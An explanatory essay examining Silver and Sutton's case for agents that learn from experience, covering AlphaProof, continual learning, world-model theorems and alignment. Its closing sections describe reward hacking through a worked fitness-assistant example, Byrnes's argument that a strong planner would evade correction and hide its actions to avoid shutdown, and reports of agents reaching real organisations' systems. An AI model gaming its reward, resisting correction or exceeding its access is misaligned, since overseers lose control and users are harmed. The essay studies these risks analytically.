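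AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, which lets another program check every step. It began with about 100,000 proofs by people, then generated 100 million more while working with the checker. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, it solved three of the six problems. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and the combined score was enough for a silver medal. But people had translated the problems into the formal language first, and some of the solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six problems.

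Chess and formal proof have exact rules. A program can check at once who has won a game or whether a proof is valid, and a failed attempt harms nobody. Silver and Sutton concede that systems like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems in the real world. They expect agents that can use computers, combined with newer ways of training models to reason, to do so. AlphaProof is weak evidence for this, because formal mathematics is also a closed problem.

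### Why learning might never end

In *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Javed and Sutton argue that a system should keep learning for its whole life, instead of learning thoroughly once, because the world is vastly bigger than any learner in it. A learner can't observe everything or store the best action for every situation. Faster computers won't remove this difficulty, partly because the world includes other people's computers, which will also get faster.

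Suppose the commuter from the first section can remember only one number about the river road. The road gets her home on time on 90% of days during dry spells and 30% during wet ones, and the two are equally common. A plain average of all her drives settles at 60%, which is 30 percentage points off in either kind of weather. If she uses a fixed learning rate of 0.2 instead, by the tenth drive of a new spell her estimate lags by only about 6 points on average, with a typical random error of another 10 to 15. She does better by giving old results less weight, even though the overall weather pattern never changes. Separate estimates for wet and dry days would be better still, but other factors, such as roadworks and school holidays, would also need their own estimates, and eventually there would be too many to remember.

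Neural networks are bad at this kind of learning. A network trained on a new task tends to forget the old one because both tasks use the same parameters, whereas people who start a new job don't forget how to read. Researchers have known about this problem in networks since the 1980s.

Networks can also lose the ability to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a network on thousands of small tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. In one version, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler model's. A simulated four-legged robot had similar trouble when the friction under its feet kept changing.

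One cause was that some of the networks' units had stopped responding to any input, so training could no longer adjust them. The researchers fixed this by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. The networks then kept learning, but the fix doesn't prevent forgetting. These networks were also tiny compared with current language models.

Developers usually avoid both problems by fixing a language model's parameters before release and letting it keep notes. This protects what the model has already learned, but the notes can be wrong. Claudius, for example, recorded a meeting that never took place.

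### Theories that contradict the data

Silver and Sutton expect new ideas to come from experience. Felin and Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that people often start with a theory that the available data contradict, and use it to decide which experiments to run.

Their main example is the Wright brothers. At the end of the 19th century, the evidence seemed to be against powered human flight. The scientist Joseph LeConte had observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, and the physicist Lord Kelvin thought heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. The German gliding pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in 1896 while attempting to fly. In 1903, Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd nine weeks before the Wrights succeeded. Someone who believed only what the record supported would have given up. The Wrights divided the problem into lift, propulsion and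 steering, and looked for the data they needed to solve each one.

Felin and Holweg argue that a system built to reduce its prediction errors can't form a belief like this, because it always moves its beliefs towards the data. They say a language model trained on everything written by 1633 would have told Galileo that the Sun goes round the Earth.

Silver and Sutton would probably agree with the point about Galileo, since they think a system that only imitates will repeat the mistakes in its data. The disagreement is over whether experience is enough to correct those mistakes. The Wrights needed a lot of experience. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures, so they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 model wings. They used theory to decide what to measure, but they couldn't have designed a good wing without the measurements.

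A learner can also have good reason to try a plan that it expects to fail. If a plan has a 2% chance of earning $100,000 and a test costs $500, the test is worth running because the average return is $2,000. Software for choosing chemistry experiments already uses similar reasoning when it picks an uncertain recipe over a safe one.

This reply doesn't explain where the plan comes from. The arithmetic can only compare options that someone has already thought of. A theory can help generate new ones, which may be part of the reason why founders who learned to state and test a theory did better in Camuffo and colleagues' trials. But most beliefs that contradict the evidence are wrong, and Felin and Holweg admit that they chose an example in which the belief turned out to be right. Even a correct belief wasn't enough for Langley, who also believed in powered flight but failed to achieve it with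 a pilot aboard.

Later results count against Felin and Holweg's claim that language models can't reason about new problems. They cited Chollet's original set of puzzles as a test of this ability, and AI systems now do well even on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series. But they consider formulating a problem a higher ability, and scores on problems set by someone else can't measure it.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

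There is also some doubt about how much of its own experience a system needs before it can experiment well. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could read about experiments and learn to run successful ones of its own.

The researchers built a small artificial world with five quantities, A to E. Some of these affected others, in a pattern that changed from one episode to the next. An expert program set each quantity in turn, observed what else changed, and used the results to make a chosen quantity as large as possible. The agent trained only by copying records of the expert's actions. In the worlds it trained on, D never had any effect on E, although the two might rise and fall together because something else affected both.

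The researchers then tested the agent in worlds where D had a strong effect on E. The agent ran experiments, found the link and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its behavior was much closer to the best strategy than to rules based on correlation. In a larger version with ten quantities, it also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when the cue marked a combination it had never seen.

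The agent had to act during the test, because watching the quantities wasn't enough to show which affected which. This supports Silver and Sutton's view that agents need to act in the world. But the agent had learned how to experiment from somebody else's records, so human data may be more useful for learning from experience than Silver and Sutton suggest. Lampinen and colleagues also found that Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, could apply strategies for experimenting to new cases after seeing a few examples with explanations.

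The test was much easier than learning science from a library. The agent had an unlimited supply of records from a nearly perfect expert, whose basic routine was simply to try everything once. Real scientists publish fewer of their failures and can rarely test every possibility. Lampinen and colleagues accept that active learning can work better than passive learning.

### What a capable agent must have learned

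Silver and Sutton want agents to plan with world models, but accurate models are hard to learn, and some researchers have hoped to do without them. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently just by reacting to it. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that under certain conditions, an agent that is competent at enough goals must contain a world model, even if nobody designed it to have one.

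The theorem has these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of situations, and the agent can get from any of them to any other. There are at least two possible actions, and the chance that an action leads to a particular result never changes.
- The agent can see the whole situation and doesn't choose at random.
- The agent can pursue any goal with up to n stages, where n is greater than 1. On each goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, it does at least 90% as well as possible.

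Someone who sets the agent goals and watches its choices can then estimate the probability P of any result of any action, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent has to pull it 50 times. Its goal is to open the door either at most k times or more than k times, and its first move commits it to one of the two. A competent agent will bet on more than k when k is 20 and on at most k when k is 45. It will switch when k is about 35, which is 70% of 50. An agent that knew nothing about the lever couldn't choose well across the whole series.

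Each pull and its result count as separate stages, so these goals have 101 stages, including the first move. With δ at 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most about 7 percentage points for these goals and about 2 points for goals with 1,001 stages.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If a result happens once in 1,000 tries, the 101-stage goals allow an error of up to 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the real probability. An agent could meet the theorem's standard of competence and still know very little about something as rare as a fatal crash. The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues showed that such an agent can be perfect at its goals while its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

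Real agents rarely meet all of these conditions. In an experiment with 20 situations and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything. For agents that choose at random, the new proof requires δ to be below a half. Cifuentes also showed that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem suggests.

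The theorem proves that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that a world model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose.

This is good support for the view that capable agents need world models, but it doesn't show whether agents should build them from human records, a simulator or their own trials. The theorem also assumes a finite world with fixed probabilities, while Javed and Sutton argue that the real world is too big for any agent to learn completely. Richens and colleagues themselves expect that where nobody can learn a good enough model in advance, agents will have to learn as they act, and that the speed of the real world will limit them.

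### When the reward measures the wrong thing

An agent that learns from experience gets better at earning its reward, but what earns the reward may differ from what its developers wanted. *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* defines reward hacking as getting a high reward through a strategy that the person who set up the reward didn't want.

Suppose a woman asks her health assistant to make her fitter, and the assistant earns one point for each beat per minute by which her recorded resting pulse falls. If she takes up running, her pulse will fall by 5 beats after 90 days. But she has been taking it just after climbing the stairs, and if she takes it in bed instead, the reading will fall by 8 beats tomorrow. With a discount of 0.99 per day, the two suggestions are worth

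running: 5 × 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 2.0 points

measuring in bed: 8 × 0.99 ≈ 7.9 points

The assistant will learn to suggest measuring in bed, which won't make her fitter. More trials won't reveal the mistake, because the assistant gets the points it predicted.

Silver and Sutton would deal with this by letting the reward change. A neural network would combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps, and would adjust how it combines them over time based on the user's satisfaction. If the woman complained that she was still out of breath on the stairs, the network would give her resting pulse less weight. They compare this to people changing the goals they set for each other when they see someone gaming those goals. They expect it to correct many bad rewards before serious harm is done, but admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

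In *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) expects this approach to work for a while and then fail catastrophically. Developers can correct a bad reward today because the system doesn't stop them. A system that was good enough at planning would foresee the correction as an obstacle to its goal and plan around it, much as someone packs a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. It might hide what it was doing until nobody could switch it off.

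Byrnes argues that user feedback doesn't help if every available combination of measurements is dangerous when a powerful system pursues it without limit. An assistant rewarded for fitness might get the most reward by forcing its user to exercise forever. Developers could reduce the danger by rewarding only short-term results, but the assistant would then lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want it to have.

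Even a perfect reward might not be enough, because an agent chooses its plans using its value function, which can be wrong about situations it hasn't encountered. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse to try an addictive drug. The drug would be very rewarding, but they expect it to be bad for them, so they never find out how it feels. That is good for them, but a developer who predicted their behavior from the reward would be wrong.

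Byrnes's argument is about future systems that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. Current language models get most of theirs from human writing, which he considers a reason to worry less about them. Nobody has built the systems he describes, so his forecast is hard to test. He thinks a solution probably exists, though nobody has found it. Silver and Sutton's answer seems adequate for a misleading pulse reading, because the user can notice it and nothing irreversible has happened. It is much less convincing when the harm is hidden or permanent.

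Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were training or testing had reached the systems of real organisations, and OpenAI paused training its most capable models.
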